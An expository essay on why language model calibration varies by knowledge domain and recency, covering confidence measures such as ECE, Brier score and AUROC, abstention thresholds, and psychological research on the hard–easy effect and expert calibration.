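# Why language model calibration varies across knowledge domains and recency

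## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often that forecaster is right. Meteorologists and psychologists studied it in people for decades before anyone applied it to language models. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those it gives at 60%, and so on for every other confidence level.

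Whether a model meets that standard depends heavily on which answers are counted. Suppose a user asks a model, without web search, for the capital of France, the US television station that first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, and the winner of an election last month. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the second question as an example of a fact about a very rare subject. The model answers all three, with 80% confidence in each. Suppose it does the same for 200 such questions and, in this invented example, gets 152 of 160 famous facts right, 6 of 20 obscure ones and 2 of 20 recent ones. It is right on 160 of 200, or exactly 80%, so on average it looks perfectly calibrated. But its confidence was too low for the famous facts and far too high for the obscure and recent ones.

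*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that one multilingual model, classifying requests in Portuguese, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.5 percentage points overall and 31.2 points on requests about dates and times. The paper attributes part of that difference to statistical bias, because the measure tends to overestimate the gap in small groups.

### Where a model's facts come from

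Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust a neural network to assign high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The model learns the capital of France because many documents mention it, but a particular television station may appear in the text once or not at all.

The training text also has an end date, and the date the developer gives for it is the stated cutoff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists it separately from the training data cutoff. The two can differ by months. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Anthropic's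 *Models overview* shows June 2026 for all four current Claude models, so an event of November 2026 falls five months past the listed date.

After pretraining, developers post-train the model, partly on human judgements of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant rather than an autocomplete system. This stage appears to damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some outputs over others.

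Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises. This is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the probabilities of all texts above some threshold probability are multiplied by a factor s, and everything is then rescaled so that the total is 1. If the model had been putting too much probability on those texts, an s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If it had been putting too little, an s slightly above 1 lowers the loss. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same size as the gap between the probability the model puts on those texts and their true share. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so there is no gap. This is a weak kind of calibration, since it holds at a single threshold and concerns the probability of texts, not the truth of answers. Reinforcement learning optimises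 something else, so it need not keep the gap at zero.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, as a number or a phrase ("I am 80% sure"). This stated confidence is visible to users and works for almost any task, but it depends on the wording of the prompt, and the numbers are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models estimate people's age at death and state how sure they were. The ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

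Another way is to read the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. They don't have to prompt the model for these probabilities, although some companies do not release them. *Express Your Doubts*, a 2025 paper, raises a serious objection to calling them confidence. It points out that a model with a 60% chance of being right about its best answer should still produce that answer every time, because doing so gives the highest accuracy. The probability of writing an answer is then different from the probability that the answer is true, so it is unsurprising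 if the first does not match accuracy. Michael and colleagues found a more practical difficulty. Their models reasoned in writing before answering, and once the reasoning contains a line such as "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of a final C is high whatever doubts came earlier. With that reservation, they compared token probabilities with stated confidence in three models and found similar calibration. Stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher.

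The remaining method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) drew 10 samples per question, took the most common answer, and used a language model to decide when two different wordings meant the same thing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model didn't know the date, which a single reply would not have revealed. However, a model that repeats the same mistake in all ten samples would be measured as certain.

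### The measures

For each answer i, every measure here uses a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most benchmarks already record the outcome. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases.

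Perfect calibration means that, for every value p,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the proportion correct:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. People tend to be highly overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

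Because overconfidence is signed, errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids some of that. It sorts the N answers into M groups by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

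The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

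### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions, using only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | +10 points |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | −20 points |

Average confidence is (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.66. Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60 and overconfidence is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06.

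ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14, more than twice as large, because the underconfidence at 30% now adds to the total instead of offsetting the rest. But ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the 60% and 30% answers are combined into one group, its average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its gap is zero and ECE drops to 0.06, even though the model hasn't changed.

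AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. Each of the three right answers at 90% is above three wrong answers and tied with the fourth, so together they score 10.5 points. The two right answers at 60% score 2 points each, and the one at 30% scores half a point. The total is 15 out of 24, or 0.625, which is slightly better than chance.

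The Brier score is 0.246. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's method for splitting this score into three parts: Brier = O + C − R. O is the variance of the outcomes, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. C is the average squared calibration gap, 0.021. R, the resolution, is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, again squared and averaged, which is 0.015. Resolution is a form of discrimination, so a model can earn a good Brier score by matching its confidence to its accuracy or by distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This model does so little of either that it would have scored slightly better, at 0.24, by giving every answer 60% confidence.

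### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has zero overconfidence and zero ECE. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its confidence scores therefore can't help a user find the 30% of answers that are wrong.

Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a person who gives 90% to each right answer and 80% to each error, and who gets 60% right. Average confidence is 86%, so overconfidence is 26 points and ECE is 0.38, but AUROC is a perfect 1. The person's numbers are wrong but easy to correct, because 90% always marks a right answer and 80% always marks an error. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) states that any rescaling that keeps confidences in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. A developer can often fix poor calibration afterwards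 with such a rescaling, but no rescaling will make the constant 70% informative.

Confidence measures for real models can also be similarly calibrated but differ in how well they separate correct from incorrect answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.036 and agreement between samples had an ECE of 0.043. That difference is well within the noise, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The ECE figures come from partly different questions, so the ECE comparison is loose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities after rescaling.

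Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, since users can't learn from a ranking whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Yona and colleagues would put discrimination first, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to pick out its errors. Which property matters more seems to depend largely on who is using the confidence score. A person with one answer and one percentage has nothing to rank it against and needs calibration, while a system that filters thousands of answers can choose its own cutoff and needs the ranking. AUROC is also hard to compare between fields because it tends to fall as a task gets harder, as Fleming and Lau point out for humans. A low AUROC in a hard field is therefore weak evidence that self-assessment is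 worse there.

### Not knowing and being miscalibrated

A model can be well calibrated on questions about obscure or recent facts even if it hasn't learned those facts. Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question, and has no reason to favour any option, can pick one at random and give it a 25% chance of being right. Over many such questions, about a quarter of the picks will be right, so the calibration is perfect. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible text has learned nothing about the language but still passes their weak test of calibration.

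A model with no information about a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates, so its confidence in any one date should be about 0.3%. If it gives that figure, it is calibrated even though its guess will probably be wrong. Missing knowledge lowers accuracy, but it leads to miscalibration only if confidence doesn't fall to match, and that failure needs a separate explanation.

### Abstention as a threshold

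A model can also decline to answer. Whether it should depends on its confidence and on the cost of a mistake. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error. Answering with a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the error penalty L or the confidence threshold t in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold rises to 90%. If there is no penalty for errors, the model should always guess.

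Real models fall well short of this rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the scores per hundred questions are −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, so even GPT-5-thinking-mini answered some questions on which it was more likely to be wrong than right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors and found that the models' stated confidence stayed almost constant, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But the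 models still failed to abstain when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering.

Even a well-calibrated model can lose many correct answers by abstaining if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yona and colleagues simulated such a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% through abstention required discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

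Uneven calibration causes a different kind of harm, because the same threshold applies to an 80% confidence in every domain. The model from the beginning gives 80% confidence to all 200 of its answers. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model answers every question. It gains 128 points on the famous facts but loses 88 on the forty obscure and recent ones, each of which it would have done better, on average, to skip.

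## The hard–easy effect in people and its competing explanations

The hard–easy effect in people is a milder version of the problem with a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in 1977, using questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Participants picked an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, according to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000). That crossover point is the middle of the 50–100% scale, and later critics thought the two were connected.

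### The original experiments

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments behind the 1977 paper. Across 16 of them, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people became less confident as the questions got harder, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

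Two of the tasks were close to impossible. Participants had to tell drawings by European children from drawings by Asian children (53% correct), or predict from a stock's price chart whether it would be up or down three weeks later (47%). In both, people were no more accurate when they were confident than when they weren't. A little knowledge made people more accurate and much better calibrated at telling European from American handwriting. Those who studied ten labelled samples correctly identified 71% of ten new ones, compared with 51% for those who studied unlabelled samples.

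The researchers worried that they had created the pattern by sorting the questions of one long test into easy and hard ones after people had taken it. So they gave a test of 50 hard questions to 48 new people and a test of 50 easy questions to another 45, and got essentially the same result. They also tested whether expertise affects calibration apart from difficulty. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 on general knowledge. They got 76% right on both sets and were equally well calibrated.

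The pattern also appears outside trivia. In a 1960 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, five listeners tried to identify words through noise. The listeners looked well calibrated on average, but they were overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clear ones.

### Confidence that moves too little

The simplest explanation is that people's confidence changes too little with difficulty. To be calibrated on a hard set of questions, people have to give confidence ratings of 50% or 60% very often and 100% rarely. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people shifted their ratings in that direction, but not far enough.

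Insensitivity to difficulty is a doubtful explanation. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) points out that researchers diagnose insensitivity from the same data it is supposed to explain, so it is closer to another name for the effect. There is also evidence that people know when a test is hard. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) reports an experiment in which 80 German students answered 50 general-knowledge questions. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 66.7%, but they got only 52.9% right. When asked afterwards how many of the 50 they had got right, they were off by only about one answer on average.

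### Strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed a psychological cause in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They argued that people attend to the strength of the evidence, meaning how clearly it points one way, and neglect its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warm the letter is and the weight is how credible its writer is.

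Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Three heads in three spins make the 60% coin 77% likely, and so do 18 heads in 33 spins. The first result looks more impressive because every spin was a head. Tversky (1990) reports in *Decision Under Conflict* that people overestimated the probability when the proportion was extreme and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large.

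The same thing happened when people predicted behaviour. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or compete. They were overconfident when predicting the choices of someone they had met briefly and slightly underconfident when predicting their own.

In his final report on the same research (1992), Tversky states that the theory can also explain the effect of question difficulty. Presumably, the little a person remembers about a hard question may all favour one answer and still be a poor guide, while on an easy question a person may have good evidence that doesn't feel striking. This is plausible but difficult to test. An experimenter can set strength and weight separately when the evidence comes from coins, but nobody knows how to measure either for a question about absinthe. Tversky concedes that evidence in real life often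 can't be split up this way.

### Random error

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two groups of studies with conflicting results. Researchers generally found people underconfident when they grouped judgements by true probability, and overconfident when they grouped them by stated confidence. Random error can produce both results from the same answers.

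In an invented example, a person gives 200 answers and accurately senses the chance that each is right, which is 90% for half of them and 70% for the other half. But a quarter of the time, the person carelessly reports 70% instead of 90%, or the reverse.

| | Reported as 90% | Reported as 70% | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers with a 90% chance | 75 | 25 | 85% |
| 100 answers with a 70% chance | 25 | 75 | 75% |
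| Expected proportion right | 85% | 75% | |

The person reports 80% confidence on average and gets 80% of the questions right, so there is no overall bias. But the person still shows a hard–easy effect, reporting an average of 85% on the easy questions, which is too low, and 75% on the hard ones, which is too high. If a researcher groups the answers by reported confidence instead, the pattern appears to reverse, and the person is overconfident when reporting 90% and underconfident when reporting 70%.

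Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence this way seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who set out to explain it. The objection has some merit, because error that cancels out on average can't explain why people are overconfident across a whole set of questions of mixed difficulty. But it can explain why overconfidence varies with difficulty, which is what matters for the hard–easy effect.

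### Trick questions

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the hard–easy effect to the questions. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger and doesn't know either population. The person looks for a cue, such as whether one city has a football team in the top national league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city of a pair had such a team in 1988/89, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this regularity will choose the city with the team, feel about 91% confident, and be right on about 91% of all such pairs.

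Quiz writers choose such pairs selectively. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone wrongly picks New York because its winters are colder. A test writer is likely to include that question and unlikely to include Berlin against Rome. A colder climate is generally a good cue that a city is farther north, but it fails on the questions that people find interesting enough to ask. The 1976 report had already warned that nobody could be perfectly calibrated on "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

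The theory therefore distinguishes selected questions, which a test maker picks, from representative ones, which are drawn at random from a defined population. To get a representative set, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. The students who had been 13.8 points overconfident on general knowledge showed almost no overconfidence about the cities.

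Some separate evidence suggests that people adjust their confidence to how hard they expect a test to be. *Option Fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites a 1987 experiment in which participants were less overconfident after learning how they had done on a few especially hard questions at the start.

But Griffin and Tversky pointed out that the students got 72% of the city questions right and only 53% of the general-knowledge ones, so the difference in overconfidence might be nothing more than the hard–easy effect. They then asked people to compare US states by population, voting rate and level of education. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49%, and people were overconfident again. The trick-question theory predicts no hard–easy effect between two representative sets of questions, so this result seemed to refute it. The result still left open whether question selection matters when difficulty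 is equal, which comparing two sets of questions couldn't settle.

### Merkle's derivation

Merkle argues that the effect can't help anyone choose between these theories, because nearly every possible judge shows it. Write d for the proportion correct on a test and f for average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Over several tests, there is a hard–easy effect if d and f − d have a negative covariance, that is, if overconfidence tends to fall as accuracy rises. Expanding the covariance gives

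$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d) = \text{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) - \text{sd}(d)\bigr]$$

The standard deviation outside the brackets is positive whenever accuracy varies at all, so the covariance is negative exactly when

$$\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

A correlation is at most 1, so it is enough for confidence to vary less from test to test than accuracy does.

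A judge whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions meets this condition, because the correlation is zero and so the left side is zero. Merkle gives the example of a student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge can show the hard–easy effect. Suppose someone takes several 20-question tests, has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and always states 80% confidence. The expected score is 16, but luck will sometimes make it 18 and sometimes 14. The person looks 10 percentage points underconfident on a test with 18 right and 10 points overconfident on a test with 14 right, which also looks harder. If f is the stated confidence, d is the proportion correct, and ε is luck, then d = f + ε, and overconfidence, f − d, equals −ε. Good luck therefore raises d and lowers f − d at the same time.

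For judges in between, Merkle assumes that a person's reported confidence is the true chance t of being right plus a random error with variance σ². If every test draws its questions from the same distribution of difficulty, the effect is sure to appear when

$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)]$$

The right-hand side is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. It is 0.167 if t is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Estimates of σ² from real people are far below that, between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle also simulated 353,495 combinations of judge and test difficulty, each with 1,000 tests of 50 questions, and found a hard–easy effect in all but 146. The exceptions all involved questions on which the judge was nearly always certain.

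### How large the artefact is

All of this concerns whether the covariance is negative. A negative covariance can still be tiny, and its size depends on how long the tests are.

Suppose that tests really do differ in difficulty, so that a judge's expected accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.08 from one test to another, and that t(1 − t) averages 0.16. The real differences in difficulty then contribute a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064 to the proportion correct, and on a test of n questions luck adds 0.16/n. For a perfect judge, overconfidence consists entirely of luck, so if overconfidence is plotted against accuracy, the slope is

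$$\text{slope} = -\,\frac{0.16/n}{0.0064 + 0.16/n}$$

With 20 questions per test, the slope is −0.56, so a test on which the judge scores 10 points higher will show 5.6 points less overconfidence, even though the judge is perfectly calibrated. This artefact shrinks toward zero as tests get longer, with a slope of −0.33 at 50 questions, −0.09 at 250 and −0.02 at 1,000.

Merkle's assumption about difficulty hides this. If all tests draw on the same distribution, they differ only by chance, and with infinitely many questions they would all be equally hard. Longer tests then bring the scores closer together without flattening the slope. Merkle calls the assumption a simplification. But the hard–easy effect is supposed to concern sets of questions that really differ in difficulty. The claim that the effect is uninformative about the judge holds for short tests of similar difficulty, but it is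 too strong for sets like these. A steep slope over long tests of very different difficulty would be evidence that the judge really fails to adjust confidence to difficulty.

The original experiments included some very large differences, with a range from 43% to 92%. Luck in answering can't account for that range. On a 50-question test, it gives one person's score a standard deviation of a little under 6 percentage points, and much of that averages out over 45 people. Luck in the choice of questions doesn't average out, because everyone who takes a test gets the same ones.

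### The review of 130 question sets

Juslin and colleagues had looked at these problems before Merkle, using real data. They name three statistical sources of a hard–easy effect.

The first is the scale-end effect. Suppose people's reports are 10 points above or below their inner probability, with equal odds, but can't leave the 50–100% scale. On a set of pure guesses, half the reports are 60%, and the other half, which would have been 40%, stop at 50%. The average is 55%, so people look 5 points overconfident. On a set where people are certain and always right, the same error gives an average of 95%, so they look 5 points underconfident. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence happens near 75%, the middle of the scale.

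They call the second source linear dependency. This is the luck in Merkle's derivation, which affects both axes because one shows accuracy and the other shows confidence minus accuracy.

The third is regression, the pattern in the random-error table, which arises because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. Juslin and colleagues accept that regression can be more than a measurement problem, because reliable overconfidence in the fields where people know least would be a real fact about them. But they doubt that it shows a bias in thinking. One popular theory held that people search their memory for reasons that support their answer and ignore the rest. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are then supposed to start searching for opposing reasons once accuracy passes 75%.

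They then collected every suitable study they could find up to June 1998. All used two-option general-knowledge questions and a 50–100% scale. A set counted as representative only if the researchers explicitly said they had sampled at random from a defined population. That gave 95 selected sets and 35 representative ones, each from different participants.

| | Selected sets | Representative sets |
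|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proportion correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average gap, ignoring its direction | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Overconfidence in hard sets, matched at 0.65 correct | 0.10 | 0.05 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of set but did worse on the selected ones, as the trick-question theory predicts. The small gap in the fourth row shows that large errors in opposite directions were not cancelling out among the representative sets. Juslin and colleagues also found no representative set with both accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence.

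To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, the last row compares the 12 representative sets on which people got fewer than 70% right with 29 selected sets of the same measured accuracy. Overconfidence was still twice as large on the selected sets, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Some of the representative sets may have had low accuracy only because of an unlucky draw of questions, which would also have inflated overconfidence on those sets. If that happened, the true difference is probably larger than the one in the table.

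The hard–easy effect appeared in both groups. The slope of overconfidence on accuracy was −0.72 for selected sets and −0.53 for representative ones. Juslin and colleagues had the raw data for 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. The slope for these sets was −0.63, and they tried to remove two of the statistical problems from the data.

To correct for the scale-end effect, they fitted a model of reporting error to almost 40,000 answers. The model implied that this error alone would produce a slope of −0.22, and removing it brought the observed slope to −0.41. To correct for linear dependency, they used a method from Joshua Klayman and colleagues, splitting each set in two and measuring difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that the same chance errors couldn't affect both measurements. This correction alone brought the slope to −0.42. With both corrections,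 the slope was −0.20, which was not statistically significant, and accuracy explained 6% of the variation in overconfidence instead of 51%.

This is good evidence that much of the effect is a by-product of measurement, but much weaker evidence that all of it is. The 95% confidence interval around −0.20 is plus or minus 0.27, so it includes zero but also −0.47, which would be a large effect. Juslin and colleagues urge caution because each correction rests on assumptions and they applied one on top of the other.

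They overstate their case when they write that their results, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory. The review means that the hard–easy effect in general knowledge no longer supports the theory, but it doesn't affect the experiments with samples of known size, where probability theory gives the right answer and nobody has to choose trivia questions.

### What survives the critique

The difference between selected and representative questions holds up best. It is based on 130 sets, it remains when difficulty is equal, and none of the rival theories predicted it. However, the studies compared differed in many other ways, and Juslin and colleagues note that the result doesn't confirm every detail of Gigerenzer's theory, such as the claim that people record frequencies automatically.

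In the original experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues made their hard test out of questions they had used before, and presumably knew which ones people tended to miss. People who know nothing get 50% right on a two-option question, so if they do worse than that, something is misleading them. Choosing questions because people got them wrong therefore tends to select trick questions, even if nobody intends it.

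Some of the insensitivity to difficulty is probably real, too. People were still 5 points overconfident on the hard representative sets, and the model of reporting error accounts for only about 2 of those points at that level of accuracy. The near-impossible tasks leave a larger gap unexplained. Average confidence was at least 65% in all 16 of the original experiments, including the ones with children's drawings and stock charts, where accuracy was about 50%. The gap there was at least 12 points, and the same model predicts about 6. Perhaps people relied on cues that seemed sensible but were worthless, in which case both the questions and the people contributed to the overconfidence.

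The critique also mostly doesn't apply to other kinds of overconfidence. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, when people gave a range they were 98% sure contained some quantity, the true value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in such ranges to random error, but they still found a modest bias. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), call this excessive certainty overprecision and find it more persistent than people's tendency to overestimate their performance or their standing relative to others.

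A cleaner test of the hard–easy effect would use long sets of representative questions that really differ in difficulty, and would measure difficulty and overconfidence on separate questions. Such a test is hard to run on human volunteers, who rarely answer more than a few hundred questions. A language model can answer many thousands, enough to make luck a minor problem, but adding more questions doesn't correct the bias from choosing trick questions.

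## Why people are well calibrated in some fields and not in others

People remain better calibrated in some subjects than in others even after researchers correct for luck. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments using methods that separate real bias from statistical artefacts, including the split-sample method described earlier.

The participants were still overconfident on the whole, but they showed little general overconfidence when choosing between two answers and a great deal when giving a range meant to contain the right number. Some people were also consistently more overconfident than others. Overconfidence differed systematically between subjects too, but not according to how hard they were. The hard–easy effect alone would have produced the most overconfidence in the hardest subjects.

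*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how large these differences can be. The study used 45 two-option questions, five drawn at random from each of nine subjects in a database of 778,169 such questions that Jack Soll, one of Klayman's co-authors, had built with colleagues. Each of the 250 participants answered 20 of the 45. One group of participants was 15.3 points overconfident about the calories in food and drinks, atomic weights, and which of two US presidents was elected first. The same group was 2.6 points underconfident about life expectancy, state populations, distances from Kansas City, film revenues and cars' fuel economy.

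Familiarity doesn't explain this division very well, since most people see calorie counts far more often than life expectancies. Some of the gap may also be luck. The researchers used a split sample to guard against this, but only five questions represented each subject, and one or two misleading ones could make people's calibration in that subject look worse than it is.

### Forecasters, bridge players and physicians

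Differences between occupations are easier to interpret, because people in an occupation make the same kind of judgement for years. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In a 1984 review of probability forecasting in meteorology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

Expert bridge players are also well calibrated. In bridge, two partners bid for the right to play a hand by promising to win a certain number of rounds, called tricks, and they find out within minutes whether they succeed. Gideon Keren (1987) asked players to estimate, after the bidding, the probability that the promise would be kept. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

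Physicians did worse in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), which observed them treating outpatients who might have pneumonia. They overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they could tell more informative symptoms from less informative ones and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. They may therefore have discriminated reasonably well between patients with and without pneumonia, even though their probability estimates were too high.

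### Keren's explanation

Keren attributed good calibration to the structure of the task. One requirement is that successive judgements be related, so that the result of one informs the next. Bridge hands differ, but players judge the same thing each time, whether the contract will succeed. General-knowledge questions are mostly unrelated, so learning that absinthe is a liqueur doesn't help anyone decide whether Rome is north of New York.

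Making related judgements improves calibration only if people learn the outcomes. A bridge player who keeps failing on contracts that felt 80% likely can give a lower estimate the next time a hand feels the same. Feedback has to be prompt, because after a few weeks the player will probably have forgotten the estimate and the reasons for it.

The judge also needs a lot of practice, because luck can hide miscalibration in small samples. Suppose someone says 80% and is right 70% of the time. After about 80 outcomes, that 10-point shortfall is twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation. An expert bridge player will have seen far more outcomes than that, but a casual player may not have, which would explain why the amateurs did worse at a game that gives everyone the same feedback.

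Theory also supports the importance of feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a judge whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect to be calibrated if they learn every outcome as they go. Without feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions using a single rule that they think has a 70% chance of being correct. Their answers will be either all right or all wrong. A confidence of 70% is sensible for each answer, but the person will end up either 30 points underconfident or 70 points overconfident. Learning the answer to the first question would have shown them whether the rule was correct. So related judgements are an advantage only when there is feedback. Without it, one wrong belief can spoil a person's calibration across a whole field.

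In *Enhancing Calibration*, Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein also found evidence that experience has to match the judgement closely. They studied how well readers could predict their scores on a test of what they had read. A practice test improved the predictions only when it drew on nearly the same knowledge and mental processes as the later test, and even then the predictions were only modestly accurate.

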